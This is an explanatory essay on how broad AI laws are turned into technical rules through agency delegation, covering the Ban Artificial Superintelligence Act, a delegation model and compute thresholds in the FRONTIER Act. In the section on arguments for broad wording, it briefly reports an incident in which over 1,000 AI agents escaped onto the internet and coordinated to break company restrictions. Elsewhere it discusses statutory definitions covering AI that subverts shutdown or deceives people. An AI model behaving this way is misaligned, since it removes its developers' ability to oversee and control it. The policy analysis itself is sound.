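# How delegated rulemaking turns broad AI laws into technical rules

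## How a broad law becomes a technical rule

In delegated rulemaking, a legislature passes a law in general terms and leaves another body, usually a government agency, to write the binding detail. The general part, which may be a goal, a duty or a prohibition, is the law's mandate. In the United States, Congress sets the mandate and an agency such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turns it into regulations. In the European Union, the European Commission and standards committees do much of the equivalent work. Laws on artificial intelligence take the same route, so anyone who wants such a law has reason to ask whether the final rule still does what the legislators intended.

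### From statute to test result

Suppose a legislature passes a law whose only operative sentence is "Nobody may develop or release unsafe advanced AI." This law and the figures below are invented.

Elected legislators write the statute, which binds everyone it covers and can be changed only by the legislature. In the United States, a change requires a vote of both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto. But developers could not obey the statute as written, because it gives no way to tell whether a model counts as advanced or how much danger makes it unsafe.

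An agency defines the law's broad terms in a regulation. It might define an advanced model by a compute threshold, such as more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and an unsafe one as a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. A US agency normally makes a regulation through notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and issues a final version. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that agency rules are legally binding, while the guidance and policy statements agencies also publish are not. The agency can amend or repeal its regulation without going back to the legislature.

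A technical standard then defines how to measure "substantial help." It might prescribe a 200-question test on laboratory planning, given to novices with and without the model, and allow a difference of at most ten percentage points between the two groups' scores. Scientists and engineers write such standards and can revise them, either in a government body or in a private committee where companies hold seats. A standard has no legal force of its own. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology influences industry without the power to make or enforce rules, because firms often adopt its standards voluntarily. A regulation can give a standard legal force by requiring firms to follow it. EU law does something similar with harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request.

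The company's own staff or an outside laboratory then runs the test and reports that the model raised novices' scores by eight points, so the agency allows the release. The result applies to one model, and nobody can amend it by a vote. But a tester more skilled at prompting might have found a twelve-point increase with the same model, leading the agency to block the release.

People two levels below the legislature set the ceiling of ten points. Though it looks like an engineering parameter, it is a decision about how much risk the public should bear. Such numbers can determine how much effect a rule has. When the 2023 US executive order on AI set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, the AI Now Institute objected that the threshold was just above the largest model then in use, so the requirement covered no system in operation.

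People disagree about which of these decisions belong to legislators. Bull (2025), in *The Once and Future Legislature*, illustrates the steps with silver kryptonite, a fictional pollutant that makes Superman too relaxed to protect the world. Someone must decide whether to regulate it, how much to regulate it (here, until the benefits to public safety no longer exceed the costs of compliance), what numerical limit that implies (100 parts per billion), and whether to fine a factory that exceeds the limit. Bull would have Congress make the first two decisions, would let an agency work out the number, and treats the fine as plainly a job for the executive. By that measure, the invented AI law stops after the first step, because the word "unsafe" shows a wish to regulate but gives the agency almost no guidance on how to weigh danger against benefit.

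### Why legislatures leave the detail to others

Gluck and Bressman (2013) asked 137 congressional staff members who draft federal laws why statutes come out ambiguous. More than 90% cited each of four reasons: the need for consensus (99%), the complexity of the issue (93%), lack of time (92%) and a wish to leave the decision to an agency (91%). Vague wording often gives a contested bill the consensus it needs to pass.

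The case for leaving technical subjects to agencies rests on expertise and speed. Sharma and Rozenshtein argue that agencies employ technologists whom Congress lacks, react faster to new risks, and can revise a rule when the technology changes. The argument from expertise is weaker for AI than for most subjects because, as they acknowledge, agencies are chronically short of money and AI companies outbid them for the people they need. Some drafters also leave out details by convention. Twenty-one of Gluck and Bressman's respondents volunteered that certain details do not belong in statutory text, even when the drafters know what they want and agree on it.

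A less flattering explanation is that delegation lets politicians avoid blame. As Bull describes the incentive, a member of Congress can take credit for solving a problem without even outlining the solution, and can blame the agency if the solution hurts somebody. Walters and Ash (2023) describe this as a widely held view of Congress and use data on state laws to test part of it, the idea that stricter courts would make legislatures do more of the lawmaking themselves. Gluck and Bressman's respondents, however, said they feel obliged to settle major questions in the statute, and Gluck and Bressman conclude that Congress delegates big decisions less often than some theorists assume. The respondents were describing their own conduct, and few people would volunteer blame avoidance as a motive. It probably plays some part, but interviews are a poor way to measure it.

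### How common broad grants are

The Nondelegation Project is a database that links almost every part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, some 190,000 pages, to the statutes that agencies cite as their authority. Patrick McLaughlin of the Hoover Institution built it with Mitchell Scacchi for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a legal organisation that wants courts and Congress to rein in delegation and that also published Bull's report. A language model classified each delegation as general (broad or vague) or specific. McLaughlin and Scacchi report in *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI* that 37% of more than 56,000 delegations are general. The share varies widely between agencies and is 72% at the Department of Justice.

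The figure is rough. McLaughlin and Scacchi (2025), in *Introduction to the Nondelegation Project (Beta), Version 1.0*, explain that they chose their language model after testing it on 18 statutes they had classified by hand, and they put its accuracy on those at 94%. They counted statutes that mix general and specific language as general, which would push the share up. But a statute needs only some language limiting its scope to count as specific, so plenty of "specific" grants may still leave an agency wide discretion. The database also omits a large block of tax regulations.

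Bull studied a smaller sample more closely, reading the statutory provisions behind the major federal rules of 2014 and 2018, most of which had an economic effect above $100 million a year. About 48% of those provisions gave the agency almost no detail on the goal, and the same share gave almost none on whom the rule should cover. For 64%, there was almost no detail on how strict the rule could be. Fewer than 8% set a number on any of the three. The ten-point ceiling in the invented AI law determines strictness, so an AI statute that left the ceiling open would not be unusual.

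Bull infers that because Congress manages a reasonable level of detail about half the time, it could do so the rest of the time but chooses not to. That doesn't quite follow, because Congress may have been specific where its members agreed and vague where they didn't, as Gluck and Bressman's interviews would lead one to expect.

### Capture and drift

When people complain that an agency has betrayed a law, they may have quite different things in mind, and the remedies differ too.

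Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as the consistent or repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through that industry's intent and action. Their closest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business. At Senate hearings in 1975, critics accused the board of using its discretion to favour the airlines. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find the industry's own part hard to prove. They do not treat a rule that suits companies as sufficient evidence of capture, because the rule could have resulted from a mistake or coincidence.

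Bureaucratic drift, which can happen without any lobbying, is the gap between the rules an agency writes and what the enacting coalition wanted, meaning the legislators and supporters whose agreement passed the law. For example, the legislators behind the invented AI law might expect independent testing, while the agency, short of staff, decides to accept developers' own reports. Congress has long worried about this kind of gap. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, a study of political control over agencies by McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, opens with the Clean Air Act amendments of 1977, in which Congress made intricate changes to the procedures the EPA had to follow when making rules.

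Expert drift is bureaucratic drift that occurs when specialists substitute their own view of acceptable risk for the law's. The scientists who chose a ceiling of ten points may have considered it reasonable by the standards of their field, while the legislators who voted for the word "unsafe" would have wanted two. Specialists can also be more cautious than legislators intended and choose a ceiling that no useful model could meet.

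Coalitional drift occurs when a later government or legislature has different aims and officials apply the same law differently. In February 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14219 directed agency heads to identify potentially unlawful regulations for repeal, though the statutes under which earlier officials had written those regulations had not changed. Supporters of the order would say it corrected drift by those earlier officials. Guarding against one kind of drift can increase exposure to the other. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) notes that a Congress of the president's own party has less reason to fear bureaucratic drift and so, in theory, should delegate more. But every such period ends, and the next coalition inherits the broad powers.

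### What the supporters wanted

To say that a rule has drifted from the law's purpose, a critic has to know what the law's supporters wanted, which is harder to establish than campaigners tend to assume. A slogan like "no unsafe advanced AI" could attract people who want development to stop for good, people who want a pause until developers can demonstrate safety, people who would accept a licensing system, and people who care mostly about jobs. Even a bill with a title as blunt as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could draw votes from all of them.

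The bargaining inside a legislature adds to the trouble. Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, whose mock dictionary entry for Congress is "a body with no head and 535 bellies", imagine a clean air bill that needs the votes of two factions. One wants the air protected without exception. The other would allow some deterioration, for instance in areas where the air is now pristine. Each would rather have no bill than a bill containing only the other's approach, which leaves three ways to write the text:

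- a compromise between the two positions;
- both positions, in separate parts of the statute, although they contradict each other;
- silence on the point.

When a coalition writes both factions' positions into a law, each faction is gambling on a favorable ruling later rather than accepting a certain compromise. A coalition can also leave a point out deliberately, and Jorgensen and Shepsle argue that it then intended the gap. An agency that fills such a gap is neither following nor defying the coalition's shared wish on that point, because the coalition never had one.

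Drift is better measured from what the enacting coalition agreed to than from what the campaign wanted. A rule that disappoints campaigners may carry out the coalition's bargain exactly, if the statute gave them less than they asked for. Reconstructing the bargain takes some care, since the staff Gluck and Bressman surveyed said that members of Congress take part in drafting in general terms and rarely work on the text. Of those staff, 69% called a committee's report in support of a bill very reliable evidence, while 14% said the same of supporters' floor speeches.

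### An empty law or a frozen one

One response is to keep the detail away from agencies altogether. It reflects an old fear that delegation will leave a law in force but without effect. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission set up by the Act satisfied the popular demand for supervision of the railroads while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further towards the railroads as it aged. Carpenter and Moss, who reprint the letter, warn that later writers have made too much of it, because Olney's prediction is not evidence of what the commission went on to do. Olney also credited the courts with having limited the commission's functions, so the agency was not solely responsible for weakening the law.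 Still, campaigners for an AI law should fear the outcome the letter describes, a statute that ends the public pressure without changing what companies do.

The opposite fear is that if a legislature refuses to delegate, a bad or outdated rule will stay in force. If Congress wrote a threshold of 10^26 operations into a statute, and developers then found ways to build equally dangerous models with less computation, only another Act of Congress could lower the number, and that can take a long time. Bull found that many of the laws cited in recent major rules are nearly a century old, and that only about 5% of the provisions in the sample had an expiry date that would force a review.

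An agency could raise or lower the threshold by amending its regulation. Sharma and Rozenshtein list the power to amend and repeal rules as one advantage of agencies, and changes of political leadership as one weakness. A new administration that wanted a looser AI rule would use its power to amend and repeal rules to get one.

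## What a ban on superintelligence leaves undecided

A real bill before Congress resembles the invented law on unsafe AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, and would pause work on "advanced" AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules for it. Anyone who tried to violate the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which the technology blogger Ganglani (2026) describes in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as dissolution by a court.

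The bill had no number when Roll Call published *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) on the day of the unveiling. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it isn't law when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its wording is still worth reading closely, because anyone who drafts a ban on superintelligence has to define superintelligence.

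### Several definitions from the same sponsors

The bill's full text was not yet out on the day of the announcement, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted, so the first definition came from a short summary. Under Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system is superintelligent if it meets either of two tests. The first covers systems with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that "can easily be modified" to reach that level. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

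A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office on the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a different list of banned systems: those that "surpass human intelligence", those that could overthrow governments, and those with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". In the summary, the new agency would only supervise the removal of the ability to subvert shutdown commands, so a developer could presumably fix the model and keep it. Building such a model would already break the law as the press release describes it.

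In Grabien's clip *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar also defines superintelligence as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". This definition depends on whether people can control a system, not on how intelligent it is. A program with little intelligence might qualify if it copied itself across the internet faster than anyone could delete it, while a highly intelligent system with a working off switch would not.

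The version unveiled on 23 September looks narrower than the summary. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports the first test as beating human performance in "most domains or tasks", and the Associated Press likewise wrote "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed". Both are paraphrases, and the journalists may have dropped "match", so the change may be smaller than it looks. If the change is real, it matters a great deal. Roll Call explains that, in ordinary usage, AI that equals human reasoning is artificial general intelligence, and AI that surpasses it is superintelligence. A ban on systems that "match" humans would therefore also cover artificial general intelligence, which several large companies openly intend to build.

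### Narrow and wide readings

The table below compares a narrow reading of each term the ban leaves open, which would cover few systems, with a broad reading. The effects are estimates for the leading models on sale in December 2026.

| Wording | Narrow reading and effect | Wide reading and effect |
|---|---|---|
| "match or exceed" human performance | As good as the best specialists, working with their usual tools and time. Few models qualify, and only in some fields. | As good as a typical adult taking a test. Leading models qualify in most written subjects. |
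| "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Nearly everything people do with their minds, including managing a project for a year. Probably no model qualifies. | A few dozen office and academic tasks. Leading models qualify. |
| "can easily be modified" | A cheap change that an ordinary customer could make. Few extra models fall under the ban. | Anything a skilled team could do with more training, better tools or many copies at once. Models well below the line fall under the ban. |
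| "undermining the U.S. government" | Taking lasting control of the state. Probably no model qualifies. | Breaking into an agency's network. Leading models might well qualify. |
| "precursor characteristics" | A large, measured effect with the safeguards switched on. Most models stay on sale. | Any sign of the trait in a laboratory. Every leading model is caught. |
| "advanced" AI (10^25 operations) | Only the computation in a model's own main training run. Flagship models are caught, some small ones escape. | All the computation behind a model, including that of any larger model it learned from. Many cheap models are caught too. |

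Ganglani reads the first two terms narrowly and concludes that nothing on the market meets the definition, partly because the best models still fail at tasks a competent intern can do. Such failures would matter if the test were "all tasks", but a system can fail at some of an intern's work and still match people across a broad range of other work. By late 2026 the leading models were better than most people at mathematics, programming and much else. An official who read both terms broadly could declare several companies' flagship products illegal, and Sanders and Casar would have the agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The definition's wording would also allow an official to read both terms narrowly and leave the market alone.

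Without the words about modification, a developer could train a model to just below the line, or make it refuse certain requests, and leave the last step to the customer. But whether a model can be "easily" modified depends on who is modifying it. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download them and train the refusals away, whereas a company that keeps its weights private controls who can retrain the model. The answer can also change over time. If researchers publish a cheap new technique in March, a model that lawfully went on sale in January may become banned even though the model itself hasn't changed. A drafter could deal with this by setting a limit on the cost of the modification and a date for judging it, but the sponsors' summary has neither.

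### Precursors and "advanced" systems

The precursor characteristics are the hardest part of the bill to interpret. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on systems that display them. They include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. But Stan, relying on the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A developer would have to stop under a ban but could continue under a watch list while someone monitored the model.

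If the provision is a ban, broad readings of its terms would prohibit ordinary AI systems and practices. Any capable chatbot can bluff in a card game when a user asks it to, which is a capacity to deceive humans. On self-modification, Ganglani points out that automated search for better training settings, a routine engineering practice, is already a weak form of self-improvement. It is hard to believe the sponsors meant to prohibit that, and a sensible department would say so in its first regulation. But that would be the department's choice, and a later department could change it.

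Uplift needs a numerical threshold, just as "substantial help" did in the invented law. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs. But a model that can help a chemist design a drug has much of the knowledge that would help someone design a poison. Whoever sets the uplift threshold will therefore also decide how much medical use is still allowed.

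The sponsors did supply a figure for "advanced" AI. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary sets the training compute threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the 2023 executive order. A rival bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition by rule.

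Even with the number fixed, somebody has to decide what to count, since companies often train small models on the output of large ones. Somebody also has to decide what a pause on "development" covers. If it covers only new training runs, companies could keep selling and repairing the models they have. If it covers any change to an advanced model, they could still sell their models but could not retrain one to fix a dangerous fault. Stan reports that once the pause ended, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

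### Who would decide

The new department would make most of these choices. An advisory board of AI experts would give it scientific and technical advice, but the secretary could reject that advice. The president nominates cabinet secretaries and the Senate confirms them. Roll Call reported that in the week of the unveiling, President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. A secretary who shared those views would have good reason to read the terms narrowly, while one who shared Sanders's views could read them broadly.

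The pause would begin at once, but the department would need a building, a budget and several hundred people before it could interpret the law. The sponsors' summary names no one to do so in the meantime. Until the department was ready, federal prosecutors would decide whom to charge, courts would decide what the words mean, and company lawyers would have to guess at both. With 20 years in prison at stake, cautious lawyers would assume that the ban applies broadly, while prosecutors wary of losing would wait for a case that it covers even when read narrowly. Judges are also reluctant to send people to prison under a law that didn't give fair warning of what it prohibits.

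The guess is harder because the ban covers development as well as deployment, and developers measure most of a model's abilities after training it. A company might learn only from its own test results that it had built a prohibited system. Once the department exists, the bill would reduce this risk by requiring firms to submit plans to it before they start development.

### The argument over broad wording

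The sponsors have argued for speed much more than for any particular wording, but a decent argument for a broad term can be pieced together from their other statements. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points to an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. If a developer can be that wrong about its own system, legislators who tried to list every dangerous ability in advance would surely miss some. A broad term lets the department act on an ability nobody had foreseen when the bill passed.

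The second strand concerns promises the companies have already made. Sanders's office cites pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to make them keep those pledges. The pledges were broad too, and each company kept the right to judge when it had reached that point. Casar objects to that arrangement, saying that voluntary commitments based on a firm's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry". Some of the industry's staff agree that the companies should not decide alone. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, as did Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was not speaking for the company.

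Both arguments support giving a public body wide power over unforeseen dangers. They are weaker reasons for the bill to leave open whether "human performance" means an average person's or an expert's, because no unexpected discovery will settle that question.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Steinhauser did not say in the statement which clauses should change. Three weeks earlier, Steinhauser had called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, so the objection may be as much to the United States stopping alone as to the drafting. Ganglani objects more specifically that a company's general counsel could not tell engineers what they may lawfully train, and that the definition could outlaw ordinary research or catch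 nothing until it is too late. That objection is fair, but it applies to almost any legal definition of a technology that does not exist yet.

### Two ways to end a halt

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the pause would end without another vote in Congress. Sanders and Casar would end it when the new body is "up and running" and has established "clear rules and model review processes". Stan describes the bill's condition as a department that is fully staffed and has set clear rules. These conditions are hard to measure, which would give the secretary some control over the length of the pause. The secretary could end it quickly by defining a small staff as full and publishing a short set of rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty or repeatedly finding the rules not clear enough. Congress could also prolong it by refusing to fund salaries. The longer the pause lasted, the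 longer models already on sale would go without successors.

Six months earlier, Sanders had proposed a halt that would end differently. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), S. 4214, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed further laws. Those laws would have to ensure, among other things, that the government approves AI products before release, that workers share in the economic gains, and that new data centres do not raise anyone's electricity bill. One of them would also have to include a provision that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Existing data centres could keep running models already on sale. Sanders introduced the bill on 25 March 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026), a bill-tracking page last updated in April, showed no cosponsors.

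The trade publication MeriTalk confused the two endings when it described the September bill's pause as lasting until Congress establishes safety rules, which is roughly how the halt in S. 4214 ends. Under S. 4214, no official can lift the halt by declaring the required work finished. It continues until Congress acts, so delay benefits those who want to keep it. A Senate minority large enough to block legislation could keep it in place for years, even after most people had concluded that the danger was under control. Under the September bill, a single department can end the pause, which is quicker if the rules are good but worse if they are weak.

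The conditions S. 4214 sets for ending its moratorium are also weaker than they look, because one Congress cannot bind the next. A later majority could repeal the moratorium without meeting the conditions on workers and electricity bills. The bill ensures only that Congress must vote publicly to end the moratorium.

S. 4214 does not eliminate delegation either. It defines an AI data centre partly by numerical thresholds, such as a power capacity above 20 megawatts combined with at least 20 kilowatts for a single server rack. But it also covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", and it doesn't assign anyone to define that phrase. A separate part of the Moratorium Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to block exports of AI computing hardware to countries without "comparable" laws, so someone in the executive branch would have to decide which laws are comparable.

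The same bill's findings quote the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 appeal whose supporters include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". Sanders does not make these conditions the legal test for ending the moratorium, which is understandable, because the statement does not specify who would decide whether they had been met. Scientific consensus could mean a vote of the National Academy of Sciences, or a survey in which 60% of AI researchers agree, or one in which 95% do. Public buy-in could mean an opinion poll, a referendum or an ordinary Act of Congress. A single favourable survey and a good month of polling would be enough to lift the ban under the loosest of these readings,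 while a few dissenting professors could keep it in force permanently under the strictest.

An appeal can leave such things open, since its purpose is to gather people who agree on a direction. But the Statement's supporters asked for a prohibition that could be lifted, while the September bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently. Some supporters may therefore want a less strict ban than the bill proposes.

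## Choosing what the statute fixes and what it delegates

For each number in an AI law, a drafter has to choose between writing it into the statute and letting an agency set it. The usual analysis of that choice comes from Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) and from David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's *Delegating Powers* (1999), which applied similar reasoning to Congress. In their models, the legislature doesn't know what the best rule is. The agency does, but it wants a somewhat different rule from the one the legislature would choose.

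### The delegation model

Suppose rules differ only in how loose they are, and let w be the best looseness by the legislature's own standards. The legislature knows only that w lies between -R and R and considers every value in that range equally likely, so R measures its uncertainty. The agency knows w exactly but prefers a rule that is looser by a fixed amount b, so it would choose w + b. This preference might come from industry influence or an honest difference of opinion. The legislature's loss is the square of the gap between the actual rule and w, so an error of two units is four times as bad as an error of one.

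If the legislature sets the number itself, its best guess is zero, the middle of the range. The error is then w, and the average of w² over the range is R²/3. With R = 3, this average is 3, regardless of what the agency prefers.

If the agency can set any rule it likes, the rule is always too loose by b, and the legislature's loss is b². When b = 1, the loss is 1, a third of the loss from guessing. When b = 2, the loss is 4, and the legislature would have done better to guess.

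The best scheme lets the agency choose any looseness up to a cap of R - b. When the agency wants to exceed the cap, the cap works like a fixed rule, so it should equal the average value of w in those cases. With R = 3 and b = 1, the cap is 2. The agency wants to exceed it whenever w is above 1, and the average of the values from 1 to 3 is 2. In general, the cap constrains the agency in a share b/R of cases, where the average squared error is b²/3. In the remaining cases, the agency chooses the looseness it prefers, and the squared error is b². The average squared error across all cases is therefore b² - 2b³/(3R).

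| Scheme (R = 3) | Cost if b = 1 | Cost if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number fixed in the statute | 3 | 3 |
| Agency has a free hand | 1 | 4 |
| Agency chooses up to a cap of R - b | 0.78 | 2.22 |

A legislature should delegate more when it is less sure of the answer and when the agency's aims are closer to its own. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress behaves roughly this way, giving agencies less discretion when the other party holds the presidency.

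The last column shows that an agency with b = 2 does worse than a guess if it is unrestrained, but better than a guess if it is capped. When an agency that prefers loose rules asks for a strict one, the legislature can believe it, and the cap preserves that information while blocking the requests that deserve suspicion. The cap falls to zero only when b reaches R. The agency then chooses zero every time, so delegating has no advantage over writing the number into the statute.

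### Where the model is too simple

In the model, the legislature has a single best rule. In Jorgensen and Shepsle's clean air example, each of the two factions would have had its own best rule, and no value of w describes what they jointly wanted.

The model also assumes the agency gets perfect knowledge for free. A real agency has to hire people who can test models, and it learns much of what it knows from the companies it regulates. Random mistakes in the agency's reading of w add their average squared error to the loss. If an agency has b = 1 and its mistakes add another 2, giving it full discretion does no better than the fixed statute. Because AI companies outbid the government for staff, free and perfect knowledge is probably the model's most generous assumption when applied to AI.

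The agency's bias can also change. If the agency is two units too loose under one president and two units too strict under the next, its average bias is zero, but the legislature's loss is still 4 in every year of both presidencies. A cap on looseness doesn't help in the strict years, so a legislature that expects power to change hands would also want a limit on strictness. The narrower the range between the two limits, the closer the law comes to setting a fixed number.

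Squared loss treats errors in either direction as equally bad. Someone who believes a single loose rule could lead to thousands of deaths would set the cap below R - b, while someone more worried about drugs that never get designed would set it above. The model can accommodate either view, but it provides no basis for choosing between them, and the agency's technical staff can't make that choice either.

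Finally, the model is static. The best rule stays the same for as long as the law lasts, which is unrealistic for AI.

### A threshold that can only go up

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on a compute threshold. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as a co-sponsor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, with three sponsors from each party, and by early September showed no action beyond referral to two House committees. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, this one will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

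The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers, so the definition settles one question that the "advanced" label in the Sanders and Casar bill leaves open. It doesn't mention the computation used to train a larger model that the new one learned from.

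A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could "by regulation increase" the figure, but nothing in the bill allows a decrease. Since a higher threshold covers fewer models, the official could only narrow the law. The wording seems deliberate, because the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* repeats it: the Under Secretary may "increase, by rule" the thresholds.

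That design makes sense for a Congress that fears an overcautious agency. The Under Secretary might lower the figure each year until university laboratories needed lawyers to comply with the law, or a later administration that disliked the industry might lower it all at once. Training also keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed figure covers smaller and smaller companies, and someone needs the power to remove them from coverage. A developer that keeps retraining the same model also adds to its running total, and could cross 10^26 without building anything much more dangerous.

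The opposite design, a figure the agency could only lower, makes sense if Congress fears that industry will capture the agency or that a secretary will share President Trump's dislike of controls on AI. It also makes sense if Congress expects developers to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

The model gives a rough idea of how much the choice matters. Suppose the statute sets the legislature's best guess, zero, and lets the agency move it in only one direction. If the agency leans loose, the legislature's loss when the agency can only tighten is 1.89 for a bias of b = 1 and 2.61 for b = 2. When the agency can only loosen, the losses are 2.11 and 4.39. Choosing the wrong direction therefore does little harm if the bias is mild, but if it is strong, the legislature would do better to fix the number or give the agency full discretion. If the agency leans strict, the figures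 for the two powers are swapped.

None of the four numbers is as good as the best cap, because each scheme starts from the middle of the range and rules out half of it. A Congress worried about a strict agency should set its floor below its own best guess, to leave the agency some room to tighten. The FRONTIER Act's floor is in the right place only if 10^26 is lower, and therefore stricter, than the figure most legislators expect to need.

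The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, even though its criteria can favor lowering it. The Under Secretary would have to set the threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and to leave out the rest, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Algorithmic advances are a reason to lower the threshold because they let developers reach the same ability with less computation. At least once every two years, the Under Secretary would have to study that evidence and publish a decision on whether to raise the threshold.

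### What efficiency does to 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which was mainly a response to an OpenAI proposal. Some of these models set new records for capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Kaplan's post as adding that in many cases the models used "considerably less", and notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. The figure therefore covers roughly what the FRONTIER Act would count.

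"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have crossed the threshold. One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under the bill. But the required safety framework, the report due on release, and the emergency power to suspend a model all apply to frontier models. None of them would cover a Claude model below the threshold, even if it outperformed every model that was above the threshold a year earlier.

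The gap is likely to widen. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account in a Chinese technology outlet, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if it did nothing to slow its research. He still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for producing training data. But the total for one training run has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

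*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would improve about 36-fold in the two years between the FRONTIER Act's reviews. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 2.8 × 10^24, and the threshold would have to fall to the same figure to keep covering models of that ability. If the threshold stayed at 10^26, it would cover only models that would have needed at least 3.6 × 10^27 operations at the start.

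The estimate is uncertain, but the argument doesn't require an exact figure. At threefold a year, the factor over two years is nine, so the threshold would still have to drop to about 10^25.

A change of that size can reverse the model's ranking. Let one unit of looseness stand for a factor of ten in the threshold, and keep R = 3, which is far more uncertainty than most people would admit to. After two years of sixfold annual gains, the whole range of sensible thresholds has moved down by 1.56 units, and the loss from the fixed number has risen from 3 to 5.4. An agency with b = 2 and full discretion still produces a loss of 4, so it now does better than the fixed number, though it did worse when the law passed. Giving an agency the power to raise the number hardly helps, since the loss is still 5.4 if the agency leans one unit strict.

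All this assumes that a given ability stays equally dangerous, which could be wrong. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screened every order, or if software makers had already patched the flaws that a model can find, a model that was dangerous in 2026 might be fairly harmless in 2028, and the right threshold could rise. A statute that only lets the threshold go up relies on defences improving faster than training methods. Any fixed number depends on some prediction of this kind, but legislators did not need to forbid the agency to lower it if that prediction proved wrong.

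Caputo (2025) identified the weakness in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, almost two years before Kaplan's post. Caputo warned that lawmakers around the world were assuming developers would improve models by enlarging the first stage of training, just as the companies were turning to other methods.

### Who can move the number elsewhere

Other AI laws use the same kind of threshold and give different people control of it.

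| Law or bill | Figure | Who can change it | Limits on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | 10^26 and $100 million in training costs | A state agency, by regulation from 2027 | Either direction, but the cost condition stays |
| SB 53, California (in force) | 10^26 | The state legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | None beyond passing a law |
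| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | The European Commission | Either direction; Parliament or the Council can object |
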